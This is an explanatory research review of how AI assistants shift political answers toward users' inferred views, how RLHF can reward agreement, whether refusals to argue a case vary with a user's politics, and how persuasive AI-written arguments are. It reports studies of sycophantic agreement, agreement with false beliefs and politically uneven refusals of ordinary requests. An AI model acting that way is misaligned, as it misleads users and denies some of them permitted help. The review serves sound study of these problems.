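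Macmillan-Scott and colleagues also tested biographies that varied ideology, race, gender, age and education. On a five-point scale, the difference between answers to liberals and conservatives ranged from 0.61 points for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Ideology was the strongest influence in every model they analysed, and the other traits had very small effects. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, by contrast, age and race changed the pattern of refusals. GPT-3.5 is an older model. The two studies also measured different behaviour, so an assistant might ignore a user's age when choosing a stance but consider it when deciding whether to answer.

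### Memory and personalization

Many assistants now store facts about a user and use them in later conversations. A user's mention of her politics in March may therefore affect an answer in June, even if she doesn't bring up politics again.

Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025), in *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, used ChatGPT's memory and custom instructions to test whether its answers change with a user's implied politics. They created two political users and a neutral one, each with four statements about diversity programmes, abortion, guns and vaccination, and never named the users' politics. ChatGPT's answers to eight other questions reflected the implied views in both reasoning and vocabulary. The study shows that this can happen, but it can't show how often because it used three invented users and a qualitative reading of the replies.

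Jain and colleagues used the students' real chat histories to test how readily five models affirmed the user when asked for personal advice. A profile distilled from the history, like those that memory features create, increased this agreement by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change, so memory doesn't necessarily increase agreement. Some models also became more agreeable after a long synthetic conversation unrelated to the user, which suggests that part of the effect comes from having any context.

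The students compared political explanations written with and without their history. Those written with it reflected the students' views more, by about a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only when the model had inferred those views correctly. This is some of the best evidence that models infer a user's views before agreeing with them, because having a lot of information about the user wasn't enough in this test. However, it covered only two models and a small group of students.

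How a system stores memories may add to the problem. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tests models after chats in which users expressed misconceptions. Models that used a memory system agreed with the misconceptions more often than models that read the earlier chats in full, and much of the increase came from the step that extracts facts to store. This may be because a short note records the user's belief but leaves out the discussion around it.

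An assistant can sometimes appropriately use what it remembers about a user. *PersistBench* (2026), a test of long-term memory, counts a failure only when a stored belief, such as a political stance, changes an answer that should be neutral and factual. By that standard, an assistant may use a stored political affiliation to draft a campaign speech but may not let it change an explanation of what a tax bill contains.

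### Pleasing the user or starting on the left?

Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, tested whether models give the answers they expect the asker to want. They collected 30,990 responses from six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Some prompts began "As a conservative Republican, I want your view", some named a progressive Democrat, and others gave no label. For the 500 survey questions that most divided American partisans, they checked whether each response was closer to Democrats' or Republicans' answers.

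| Who is asking | Share of questions answered more like Democrats (range across models) |
|---|---|
| No label | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative label cut the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, depending on the model. On the response scale, answers moved about eight times as far to the right as they did to the left.

Törnberg and Schimmel then took the 30 most divisive questions and asked each model, before it answered, which answer the asker wanted to hear. When the asker had no political label, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time. That rose to 87% for a progressive asker and fell to 19% for a conservative one. When the models described the unlabelled asker, 94% of their replies mentioned a researcher, pollster or academic. Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that models partly adapt their answers to an imagined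 left-leaning researcher. A progressive label then changes little, because the models had already assumed a similar asker.

A simpler explanation, which doesn't need the imagined researcher, is that a model's own answers start on the left and it moves toward whoever is asking, so it has further to go to reach a conservative. The shares in the table fit this well. At the midpoints of the published ranges, the conservative label lowered the share by about 45 points out of a possible 73, and the progressive label raised it by about 14 out of a possible 27. As proportions of the maximum possible change, the two shifts are much closer, at roughly 60% and 50%.

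Törnberg and Schimmel point out that the models furthest to the left without a label moved furthest to the right with the conservative label (correlation 0.80). They take this as evidence against a third idea, that training made models resist conservative users. The correlation does count against that idea, but it doesn't show which of the other two is right, because a model that starts further left also has more room to move right.

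Another of their checks favours the simpler account. When they described the asker as an ordinary American or as a retiree filling in a postal survey, the answers moved right by only about 0.03 on their distance measure, compared with 0.47 for the conservative label. If the left lean came mostly from tailoring answers to what an academic wants to hear, replacing the academic with a retiree should have removed more of it. The 75% figure may also partly reflect the answers the model would give anyway, even though it was asked what someone wants to hear.

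Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, measured the distances more directly. They used system prompts (background instructions that users usually don't see) to tell seven models to hold a given ideology. Without such instructions, all seven were on the progressive side of the social scale and six were also on the economic left. The researchers recorded, on scales from 0 to 100, how far each model moved and how close it came to the extreme it was told to adopt.

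| Instructed ideology (strongest version) | Average distance moved | Average distance left to the target |
|---|---|---|
| Economic left | 37.8 | 7.9 |
| Economic right | 52.0 | 11.5 |
| Socially libertarian | 25.5 | 27.3 |
| Socially authoritarian | 49.3 | 17.1 |

On economics, the models moved further when instructed to take right-wing positions, but ended closer to the target when instructed to take left-wing ones. Measuring only movement would make them seem easier to push to the right, when they had started further from the right-wing target. Starting position explains the social results less well, because under authoritarian instructions the models both moved further and ended closer to the target. These instructions told the models what to believe, whereas Törnberg and Schimmel told them who was asking, and the two can have different effects.

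The direction of the imbalance varies. In the study of loaded wording, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that questions phrased for the side liberals usually favour moved the models' answers 0.74 points from their answers to ordinary survey questions, while questions phrased for the other side moved them only 0.23 points. If only distance from the starting point mattered, the second shift should have been larger. The comparison is rough because the survey questions and the loaded ones differed in content.

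The left lean is therefore probably the models' default for the most part, and to a lesser extent an accommodation to a user they assume is a researcher. On both accounts, the models adapt to a user who reveals her politics, and all six did so in both directions. Neither account shows that a model answers as it does because it predicts which answer the user will welcome. As Törnberg and Schimmel note, a model's stated reasons can differ from the computation that produced its answer.

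### How training rewards agreement

Developers usually train assistants partly through *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People compare pairs of replies and choose the one they prefer. A second model, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices, and the developer trains the assistant to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. If people tend to choose replies that agree with the user, the assistant can learn to agree with users.

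Two early papers supported this explanation. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) found that models often gave the answer a user seemed to prefer, and that training on human feedback could make this worse. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that people were more likely to prefer a reply that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for the reply's truthfulness and other qualities.

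Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when the training increases agreement. In an idealised version, it changes the probability of each reply *y* to a message *x* as follows:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here π<sub>old</sub> is the probability before the training, *r* is the reward, and β is how strongly the training favors higher reward. Suppose a model agrees with a user's mistaken claim half the time, and an agreeing reply always earns one point more than a correction. With β = 1, the training multiplies the odds of agreement by *e*, about 2.7, so the model agrees 73% of the time. With β = 2, it agrees 88% of the time.

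A biased reward changes little where the model is already confident of the answer. A model that started out agreeing with the claim only 1% of the time would still agree less than 3% of the time at β = 1.

The bias in the rewards comes from human comparisons between a reply that agrees with the user and one that corrects them. Shapira and colleagues show that, under standard assumptions, the reward favours agreement if the log-odds that people prefer the agreeing reply are positive on average. The reward can therefore favour correction even when people choose agreement more often. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of comparison, and agreement wins 60% of the time in nine of them but only 1% of the time in the tenth. Agreement wins 54% overall, yet the average log-odds are slightly negative, because people's strong preference for correction in the tenth kind outweighs their mild preference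 for agreement in the other nine.

When people reward a model for agreeing with liberal users on some questions and with conservative users on others, the model learns to agree with both, even if the data are perfectly balanced between the parties. The resulting bias doesn't favour either party, so a developer can't remove it just by adding more conservative or more liberal examples.

To see how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. They generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the mistake for each question, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. When the researchers generated several replies to one of these questions and kept the highest-scoring one, agreement became more common as they generated more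 replies, while on the other questions it became rarer. A model trained with a reward model also agreed with wrong answers more often than its predecessor.

So the reward favoured correction on most of the questions, and this kind of training can reduce agreement as well as increase it. The questions had right answers, so a reward model could score responses on accuracy as well as agreement. Whether abortion should be legal has no right answer, and assistants may be more likely to side with the user on questions like that, but the experiment didn't test this.

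OpenAI's experience suggests the problem also arises in real products. According to *Don’t Let AI Choose Your Politics For You*, the company withdrew an update that had made its assistant echo users' assumptions and emotions. It then promised to rely less on short-term feedback and on guesses about what users intend.

Political mimicry could still have other causes. People often write for readers who share their views, so a model trained to predict ordinary text might continue a conservative's message in a conservative way even before anyone rates its replies. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues acknowledge that their results don't identify the cause. Researchers would need to compare the same model before and after each stage of training to find it.

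### When agreement is not the explanation

A tendency to please users would not by itself explain why assistants respond differently to liberals and conservatives, because it should lead them to accommodate both equally. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates*, Elbouanani, Taleb and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 5,376 real debates from Debate.org as conversations between a user and a model, and recorded whether the model endorsed the user's argument. By the end of the conversations, the four Qwen and Llama models they tested had endorsed 39.0% of left-wing users' arguments and 15.5% of right-wing users' arguments. After adjustment for differences such as the user's apparent expertise, the gap was 7.6 percentage points.

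Part of that gap could arise because left-wing users defend positions the models already tend to endorse. The researchers therefore ran conversations with simulated users in which left-wing and right-wing speakers defended the *same* position. The models still endorsed left-wing users 13.6 points more often. In another test, the model saw both sides of each original debate, so it couldn't agree with both. It preferred the left-wing debater in 61% of the relevant comparisons and the right-wing debater in 33%.

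The models may have favoured left-wing reasons rather than left-wing people. Two simulated users might oppose the same tax increase, one because it burdens workers and the other because it expands the state. The study can't fully separate how the models responded to an argument from how they responded to the person making it.

Training text can change this preference. The researchers further trained copies of a small Qwen model on political articles from either Wikipedia or Grokipedia, xAI's AI-written encyclopedia. The Wikipedia version favoured left-wing users by 13.1 points, and the Grokipedia version favoured right-wing users by 1.2 points. In a larger Qwen model, the left-wing advantage fell from 8.6 points to 0.1. Training text can therefore lead an assistant to treat users unequally, even if its developer has removed every reward for agreement.

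### From a user's politics to a refusal

A tendency to please users doesn't by itself explain why an assistant would refuse to write an argument they probably disagree with. If a conservative asks for the best case for gun control, the most pleasing response would be to write it. Something else must lead the assistant to give more weight to the views it infers he holds than to his request.

A model may have learned to avoid text that clashes with the user's beliefs, and may apply the habit even when the user asks for such text. The difference may also come from safety training, which teaches a model to decline requests that look harmful. A request to argue for abolishing the Second Amendment may look like ordinary advocacy from a liberal, but like bait or a search for material to ridicule from a conservative. The refusals that Li and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 fit either explanation. No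 published experiment seems to have tested whether models refuse such requests because the user's politics make them look ill-intentioned.

Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' results hint that a user's background still affects whether a model answers. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave usable ratings for only 59% of their prompts with biographies, and its failure rate was higher when the biography described a conservative. But the prompts were survey questions, not requests to argue for one side. The failures also included replies that the researchers couldn't interpret, so the results don't show that the model treated conservatives as suspicious.

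An innocent explanation is also possible, since context often helps an assistant judge what a user intends, and ignoring it would lead to worse decisions. If someone has just described a plan to harass a neighbour, an assistant has good reason to be wary when he asks for a political leaflet to post through her door. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025), a study of how people react to refusals, found that every style of refusal displeased users, though partial help displeased them least. It concludes that detecting intent accurately is still valuable because it lets the system save its refusals for users who mean harm.

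A user's party affiliation is much weaker evidence of intent than a stated plan, since people often have ordinary reasons to ask for the other side's arguments. If suspicion causes these refusals, they should become rarer when the user gives a believable purpose, such as preparing for a debate. A stated purpose should reduce refusals less if the model is avoiding text that clashes with the user's beliefs.

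### The developer's choice

A developer could train an assistant to give everyone the same answer. That would remove mimicry, but any slant in the answer would then reach every user. Since all the models Bućan and colleagues tested started on the progressive side of the social scale, conservatives would more often get an answer they disagree with. The assistant would also lose some useful flexibility, such as being able to explain a policy in terms that matter to the person asking.

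An assistant that adapts to its users can serve people with different values. Someone who wants a letter to her senator needs it to express her position, not the developer's. But the same assistant may tell her what she wants to hear when she is trying to find out what is true. Bućan and colleagues observe that a model whose answers change a lot with the user's politics may have learned to work with many points of view, or only that agreement is rewarded, and that the size of the change isn't enough to tell which.

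Refusing spares the developer from appearing to endorse anything. It also annoys users and leaves them without the argument they asked for. If refusals depend on a user's politics, this happens to some people more than others.

Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever the assistant endorses a user's false belief, just large enough to stop training from making such agreement more common. The developer would need a reliable way to detect agreement, which is hard when a reply signals it only through emphasis, and a list of false beliefs, which nobody can supply for questions about values. Applying the penalty to all political messages would discourage the assistant from writing a persuasive letter for a user who agrees with the letter's conclusion. Refusals would avoid the penalty because they endorse nothing, so the correction could lead the assistant to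 refuse more often.

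## Are political arguments more persuasive when tailored to the listener?

Tailoring usually helps a little, but far less than making the argument at all. In the largest experiment with AI, a conversation moved people's opinions by 8.5 points on a 100-point scale, and giving the model personal information about them added 0.43 points. If an assistant refuses to argue a case for some users, they lose something closer to the 8.5 points, so refusals could affect public opinion more than tailoring does. But researchers paid these participants and chose the arguments for them, and most of the effect wears off within a year.

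### Three effects in one message

Suppose a voter rates her support for a carbon tax at 40 out of 100. A standard argument would raise her rating by 8 points, to 48. The argument that tested best among people of her age and party would raise it to 49, and one written specially for her would raise it to 50. Tailoring therefore adds 1 or 2 points to the effect of a standard argument. A study that compared only the specially written argument with no argument would report a 10-point effect, and a careless reader could credit all of it to tailoring.

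Choosing or rewriting arguments for each listener helps only if different people respond best to different arguments. Suppose argument A moves younger voters 8 points and older voters 4, while argument B moves them 3 and 7. If the groups are equally large, sending everyone A moves voters 6 points on average, and sending each group its better argument moves them 7.5. If A worked better in both groups, a campaign would gain nothing from knowing people's ages.

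### Human-written messages

*Microtargeting* means using data about people to choose or write political messages for individuals or narrow groups. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) calls a 2023 study by Ben Tappin and colleagues the most extensive evaluation to date. That study tested choosing among existing messages. Tappin's team first showed Americans a range of policy advertisements to learn which worked on whom. They then ran new survey experiments comparing targeted advertisements with the single best advertisement and with ones picked at random. When all the advertisements promoted the same policy, targeting outperformed both alternatives by an average of 70% or more. Most of that advantage came from one of the two policies studied, and matching people on more than one characteristic added no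 detectable benefit. A large percentage gain can also be small in absolute terms, because a single political message rarely changes people's views much.

*Moral reframing* means arguing for a position in terms of values held by people who usually reject it. In experiments published in 2015, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that conservatives supported same-sex marriage more after reading an argument about patriotism than after reading one about fairness. Liberals supported military spending more when the argument concerned fairness. Jan Voelkel and Feinberg found in 2018 that arguments against a presidential candidate also worked better when they drew on the values of the candidate's supporters.

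A larger test by Voelkel, Joseph Mernyk and Willer in 2023 covered 4,138 Americans in two experiments. A fictional candidate presented a progressive economic programme by appealing either to patriotism, family and tradition or to equality and social justice. Conservatives and moderates both supported him more when he appealed to the conservative values. A frame that also wins over people it wasn't aimed at may simply be the better message for a wide audience. These studies mostly compare one moral frame with another, so they can't measure how much reframing adds to a good argument that doesn't appeal to particular moral values.

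### Messages that AI writes for one reader

Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 write 200-word messages for people as they took an online survey. Some people read a message tailored to between one and nine of their real characteristics, such as age, education and party. Others read a message tailored to the wrong characteristics, and others read the best general message GPT-4 could write. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of message moved opinion, compared with a control group.

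| Issue | Tailored | General | Tailored to the wrong characteristics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.0 | 6.4 | 8.0 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.3 | 11.9 | 4.2 |
| Support for NATO | 5.6 | 8.4 | 1.0 |
| Renewable energy | 0.4 | 1.1 | 0.1 |
| Weighted average | 4.8 | 6.2 | 3.1 |

On average, the tailored messages were not significantly more or less persuasive than either alternative, and using more characteristics to tailor them didn't help. But the experiment doesn't rule out a small benefit. The published averages and p-value imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −3.6 to +0.8 points for the difference between tailored and general messages.

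Francesco Salvi and colleagues did find a benefit from tailoring in a 2025 study of live debates. They assigned 900 people to debate either another person or GPT-4, and gave some opponents of each kind personal details about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. People who debated GPT-4 with those details had 81% higher odds of agreeing more with their opponent afterward than people who debated a human without them. If 40% would otherwise have crossed some threshold of agreement, this would raise the share to about 55%. Without the personal details, GPT-4 had no significant advantage over humans. But the 81% figure combines the effects of facing GPT-4 and of personal information, and its confidence interval runs from 26% to 161%.

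*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested tailoring in a much larger experiment, in which 19 models argued for positions on 707 British political issues with 76,977 adults in the UK. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, and the control group had no persuasive conversation. The researchers personalized the arguments by telling the model the person's initial opinion and reasons, training it on conversations labelled with personal data, or using a second model to choose the reply most likely to persuade that person. On average, personalization added 0.43 points to an effect of 8.5 points, and none of the three methods added more than 1 point.

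Other changes mattered more:

| Change | Added effect in points |
|---|---|
| Personal information about the listener | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power to train the model | 1.59 |
| Instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be persuasive" | 2.29 |
| Choosing replies by predicted persuasiveness (downloadable models) | 2.32 |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.50 |

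The last two come from *post-training*, the training and adjustment that follow a model's initial training on text. A developer can therefore make an assistant more persuasive to everyone without knowing anything about its users. Models instructed to use moral reframing were less persuasive than models simply instructed to persuade. As Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues acknowledge, this result reflects how well these models used the technique, and human speakers may use it better.

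### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study compared the tailored message with. On NATO, Hackenburg and Margetts found that correctly tailored messages beat wrongly tailored ones by nearly 5 points but did worse than the general message by nearly 3, and both differences were statistically significant. Without the general message, they would have reported that tailoring worked on this issue. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), a review, concludes that targeted messages rarely beat the single message that works best across the whole population. Tappin's team found an exception, but they had first tested real messages on people, whereas Hackenburg and Margetts had GPT-4 infer what would appeal to someone from a list of characteristics.

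Hackenburg and Margetts suggest three possible reasons why tailoring GPT-4's messages showed no clear benefit. The model may not know what particular groups believe. It may treat all Democrats as one typical Democrat and put off those who don't fit. Or the best case for a policy may depend little on who is listening. In *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024), they stress that they tested demographic tailoring with one model and don't conclude that personalization can't work.

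Personality may be a better basis for tailoring than demographics. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting in the age of generative artificial intelligence* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) found a small advantage for political advertisements matched to the reader's personality. *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* (2025), by the same group, found that pop-up warnings didn't remove this advantage. However, the 2024 study measured how persuasive people thought the advertisements were, and people can call an advertisement persuasive without changing their minds.

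A study needs tens of thousands of participants to reliably detect a gain of 0.43 points, so smaller studies will often miss a real gain of that size. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found effects of about 2.5 to 4 points for AI-written arguments, but neither customizing the argument nor making it interactive was clearly better than one generic message.

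Tailored and untailored arguments are also harder to separate in a conversation, because even a model that knows nothing about a person beforehand can answer the objection she has just typed. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that reading a 200-word message from GPT-4o moved people 6.1 points, and talking with it moved them 2.9 points more. For GPT-4.5, the message moved people 6.9 points and the conversation added 3.6. So about a third of the effect of a conversation comes from something a short message lacks. Some of this may come from answering the person, which is tailoring in the ordinary sense, and some may come from the conversation being longer and containing more facts. The 0.43 points cover only the gain from information about the listener that the model wouldn't otherwise have had.

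### What AI argument does without personal data

In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether AI chatbots could persuade voters before three national elections. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* reports that more than 2,000 participants in the American part talked for about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, about four times the average effect of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020. Smithsonian magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports a shift of just over two points among Harris supporters who talked with the pro-Trump chatbot, and larger effects in Canada and Poland. The arguments were somewhat tailored, because the researchers gave the chatbot each voter's written reasons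 for supporting a candidate.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders. In its three experiments on political attitudes, British participants rated a policy position, discussed it by text with an AI system or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. Random members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI systems moved it by about 13. Among people who had opposed the position, 48% supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking with a person, depending on the group that person came from.

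AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and its replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters. When the researchers limited AI to the debaters' message length and typing speed, it made only about 12 claims, and its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much they changed people's minds.

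Experiments on conspiracy theories also suggest that the evidence itself persuades people. In *Just the Facts* (2026), researchers removed the instruction to persuade but still let the AI offer facts and counterarguments. People's belief in the conspiracy fell by 11.6 points on average, not detectably less than when the AI was instructed to persuade. Telling people that the AI would try to change their minds didn't detectably weaken the effect either.

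AI can change people's political beliefs without improving them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found that participants could barely tell when a persuader's claims were inaccurate. In the 2025 experiment, instructing GPT-4o to use facts and evidence made it more persuasive but cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports that models could raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it, and that a later correction could reverse the increase. A user who hears a misleading argument may therefore stay misled if the assistant then declines to argue the other side.

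Ordinary conversation with a model may have much less influence. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had American voters discuss a policy with a model that either behaved as usual or was instructed to argue one side. The instructed models moved opinion by more than 10 points relative to the models behaving as usual, which had no detectable persuasive effect. A model's usual political lean may therefore influence users less than whether it will argue a case.

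### Weaker arguments for one side

An assistant that agrees to argue both sides may still argue one of them less well. In *The AI's Poker Face*, Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) had 616 people in Britain either talk aloud with GPT-4o about feminism for about ten minutes or, as a control, record their own views. GPT-4o was told to hold that feminism has not gone far enough in some conversations and that it has gone too far in others, and in the rest it was assigned no position. On an 11-point scale, the pro-feminist version moved opinion 0.96 points toward its side, while the opposing version moved it 0.38 points the other way. The version with no assigned position also moved people in the pro-feminist direction.

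GPT-4o may have argued more effectively for the side it leans toward, and the researchers found that it used different rhetorical techniques for the two positions. But listeners may also have been easier to persuade in one direction than the other. The model was instructed to hold its position only "if tenable", so it may have conceded more when defending the less familiar side. The experiment covered one topic and a model that OpenAI has since replaced.

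The election study shows a similar imbalance, since the pro-Harris chatbot moved Trump voters further than the pro-Trump chatbot moved Harris voters. Trump voters may have been more open to persuasion. However, Lin and colleagues found that the models made more inaccurate claims when arguing for right-wing candidates in all three countries. An argument with more errors informs listeners less well, even if it is just as persuasive.

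Persuasiveness also depends on which assistant a person uses. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people. Overall, the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Claude models were the most persuasive and Grok the least. If supporters of different parties prefer different assistants, some could get more persuasive arguments than others, even if no assistant adjusts to its user's politics.

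A half-hearted answer could disadvantage a user nearly as much as some refusals. In the debater experiments, limiting AI to short, slow replies reduced its effect by 4.2 points, about ten times what personalization added in the 2025 experiment. An assistant that gives one user a full argument and another a few sentences might produce a similar gap, depending on what the shorter answer leaves out. In *Just the Facts*, asking for concise but persuasive replies halved their length and cut the number of claims by a third without detectably weakening the effect.

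### Withholding compared with tailoring

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that AI companies could influence political contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. The same reasoning applies to an assistant that argues a position only for some users. If an argument moves a listener 8.5 points and a refusal does not move him at all, each extra refusal per hundred requests reduces the average effect by 0.085 points. Refusing uncongenial requests about 5 percentage points more often than congenial ones would therefore lead to a loss of 0.43 points, which equals the average gain from personalization.

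GPT-3.5's gap was 30 percentage points on the requests that Li and colleagues selected, which would mean losing about 2.6 points per uncongenial request. A more typical set of requests might have a 9-point gap, which would still mean losing about 0.8 points. Both figures are rough because they combine refusals by an old model in American politics with persuasion by newer models in Britain. Current assistants may also refuse much less often.

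They also assume that a refused user hears no argument at all. In practice he might get a balanced summary, reword his request or search the web, and each of these would reduce the loss. The size of the reduction depends on whether people look for arguments they disagree with. But 8.5 points may understate what he misses. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated an average effect of 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with the position, compared with 9.4 across all participants. People who already agree have less room to move. However, Aldahoul and colleagues found that people moved less when the model argued against their own party, so the larger figure may not apply to strongly partisan questions.

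The comparison also measures only how far opinions move, and an argument can be worth hearing even if it changes nobody's mind. If the user wanted an op-ed, its readers would have seen a fixed text, so the effect of 6 or 7 points that Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found for short messages is a better guide than the effect of a conversation. Even that estimate is probably too high, because many people who come across an op-ed won't finish it.

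### From paid participants to people who ask

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between receiving a message and accepting it. In most persuasion experiments, researchers guarantee that people receive the message by paying them to take part. A campaign can't guarantee this, and most people would rather do something else than debate politics with a chatbot.

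Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested a setting closer to everyday use. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single openly persuasive conversation. The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, and the open conversation moved it by 0.36. On a question with two possible answers, these shifts are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points. The 21 points can't be compared directly with the 8.5 in the British experiment, which measured movement along a 100-point scale.

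The covert arguments may have done little because people rarely raised the topic. Zu's conversation logs also suggest that politics seldom comes up in short chats. Secrecy is a less likely explanation, since *Just the Facts* found that telling people about the attempt to persuade them made no detectable difference. Timing may also have helped the open conversation, because persuasion is usually strongest right afterwards.

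Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger of AI persuasion, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. That is a good reason to worry less about an assistant that slips politics into other conversations, but it is less reassuring about refusals. Someone who types "convince me that we need stricter gun laws" has chosen an openly persuasive conversation, and a refusal prevents it.

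He may respond differently from a paid participant, though. The argument could move him further if he asks because he is having doubts, but it may not move him at all if he wants to rehearse for a debate or find weak points to attack. Researchers assigned participants to conditions in Velez and colleagues' experiment, as in the others, so the 21-point effect of its open conversation doesn't show how people who ask for an argument would respond.

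Real-world evidence is limited. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), Tadepalli argues that if AI were as persuasive in practice as in experiments, its effects should already be visible in politics, and that they aren't. A shift of a point or two would be hard to see in election results, so the lack of visible effects is better evidence against large effects than against small ones. AI can also affect what people do. In Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' fundraising experiment, people gave Save the Children 14.7 percentage points more of a £1 bonus after talking with AI than after talking with professional canvassers. When the researchers offered them a new bonus about four and a half months later, neither kind of conversation had a detectable effect on how much they gave.

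The effects on opinion also fade, though not completely. In the 2025 experiment, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues contacted 2,782 participants again five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, no longer distinguishable from zero. The remaining 1.9 points, with a confidence interval of 0.4 to 3.3, are probably more than personalization added on the day of the conversation. It is unknown whether repeated conversations would sustain the effect.

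## Do people ask for arguments they disagree with?

People sometimes ask for arguments they disagree with, but they more often look for arguments on their own side. In experiments, they choose information that supports their views about two times out of three, though they tend to choose opposing information when they need it for a task. Nobody seems to have counted how often chatbot users ask for opposing arguments. In the closest experiment, about one query in twenty leaned against the user's own view. Someone who asks for an opposing argument has already overcome the usual reluctance, so a refusal turns away one of the few people who wanted to hear the other side. The refusal does less harm if they only wanted something to rebut, or if they can easily find the argument elsewhere.

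### Why people avoid the other side

The best-known explanation for selective exposure is discomfort. In 1957 the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel an unpleasant tension, which he called *cognitive dissonance*, when two things they believe conflict. A smoker who learns that smoking causes cancer can relieve the tension by quitting or by dismissing the evidence. According to *Not for All the Tea in China!*, a study of ideology and dissonance, Festinger thought people would also avoid considering information that contradicts their views. A gun owner might skip a good article on gun control because she expects reading it to be unpleasant.

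She might also skip it because she doesn't trust the newspaper. In *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, Peterson and Kagalwala argue that partisans judge the other side's outlets by negative and inaccurate stereotypes. They linked survey answers to web-browsing records and found that people were hostile to outlets they rarely visited, and they argue that contact with those outlets can improve people's opinion of them. An assistant's argument doesn't carry a partisan newspaper's name, so some people might accept it more readily if they trust the assistant.

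People also ask for arguments because they are useful. Someone writing a letter in favour of gun rights needs arguments for gun rights, while someone preparing to debate a gun-control campaigner needs to know the campaigner's arguments. Neither request is strong evidence of how open-minded the person is.

### Two times out of three

In a typical experiment on selective exposure, participants give an opinion or make a decision, then choose what to read from a list of titles. Half the titles support their view and half oppose it. *Feeling Validated Versus Being Correct* (Hart, Albarracín and colleagues, 2009) combined 91 such studies, with just under 8,000 participants in total. On average, participants chose supportive over opposing information at odds of 1.92 to 1, or about 66 times in 100. Albarracín told the Illinois News Bureau it was good news that people will seek out the other side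 close to one time in three.

The preference varied a good deal with the situation. The table shows its size in standard deviations (*d*) and the approximate share of choices that would favour the person's own side, based on the researchers' conversion between *d* and odds.

| Situation | *d* | Own-side choices |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.36 | 66% |
| Political issues | 0.46 | 70% |
| Issues tied to lasting values | 0.51 | 72% |
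| Closed-minded participants | 0.69 | 78% |
| Open-minded participants | 0.11 | 55% |
| Articles from non-experts | about 0 | 50% |
| Supporting side more useful for a task | 0.54 | 73% |
| Opposing side more useful for a task | −0.39 | 33% |

Participants chose the opposing side about two-thirds of the time when it was more useful, for example because they expected to debate the issue. This reversal is based on only 11 of the 300 groups of participants, and the figures for closed-minded and open-minded people are based on six groups each.

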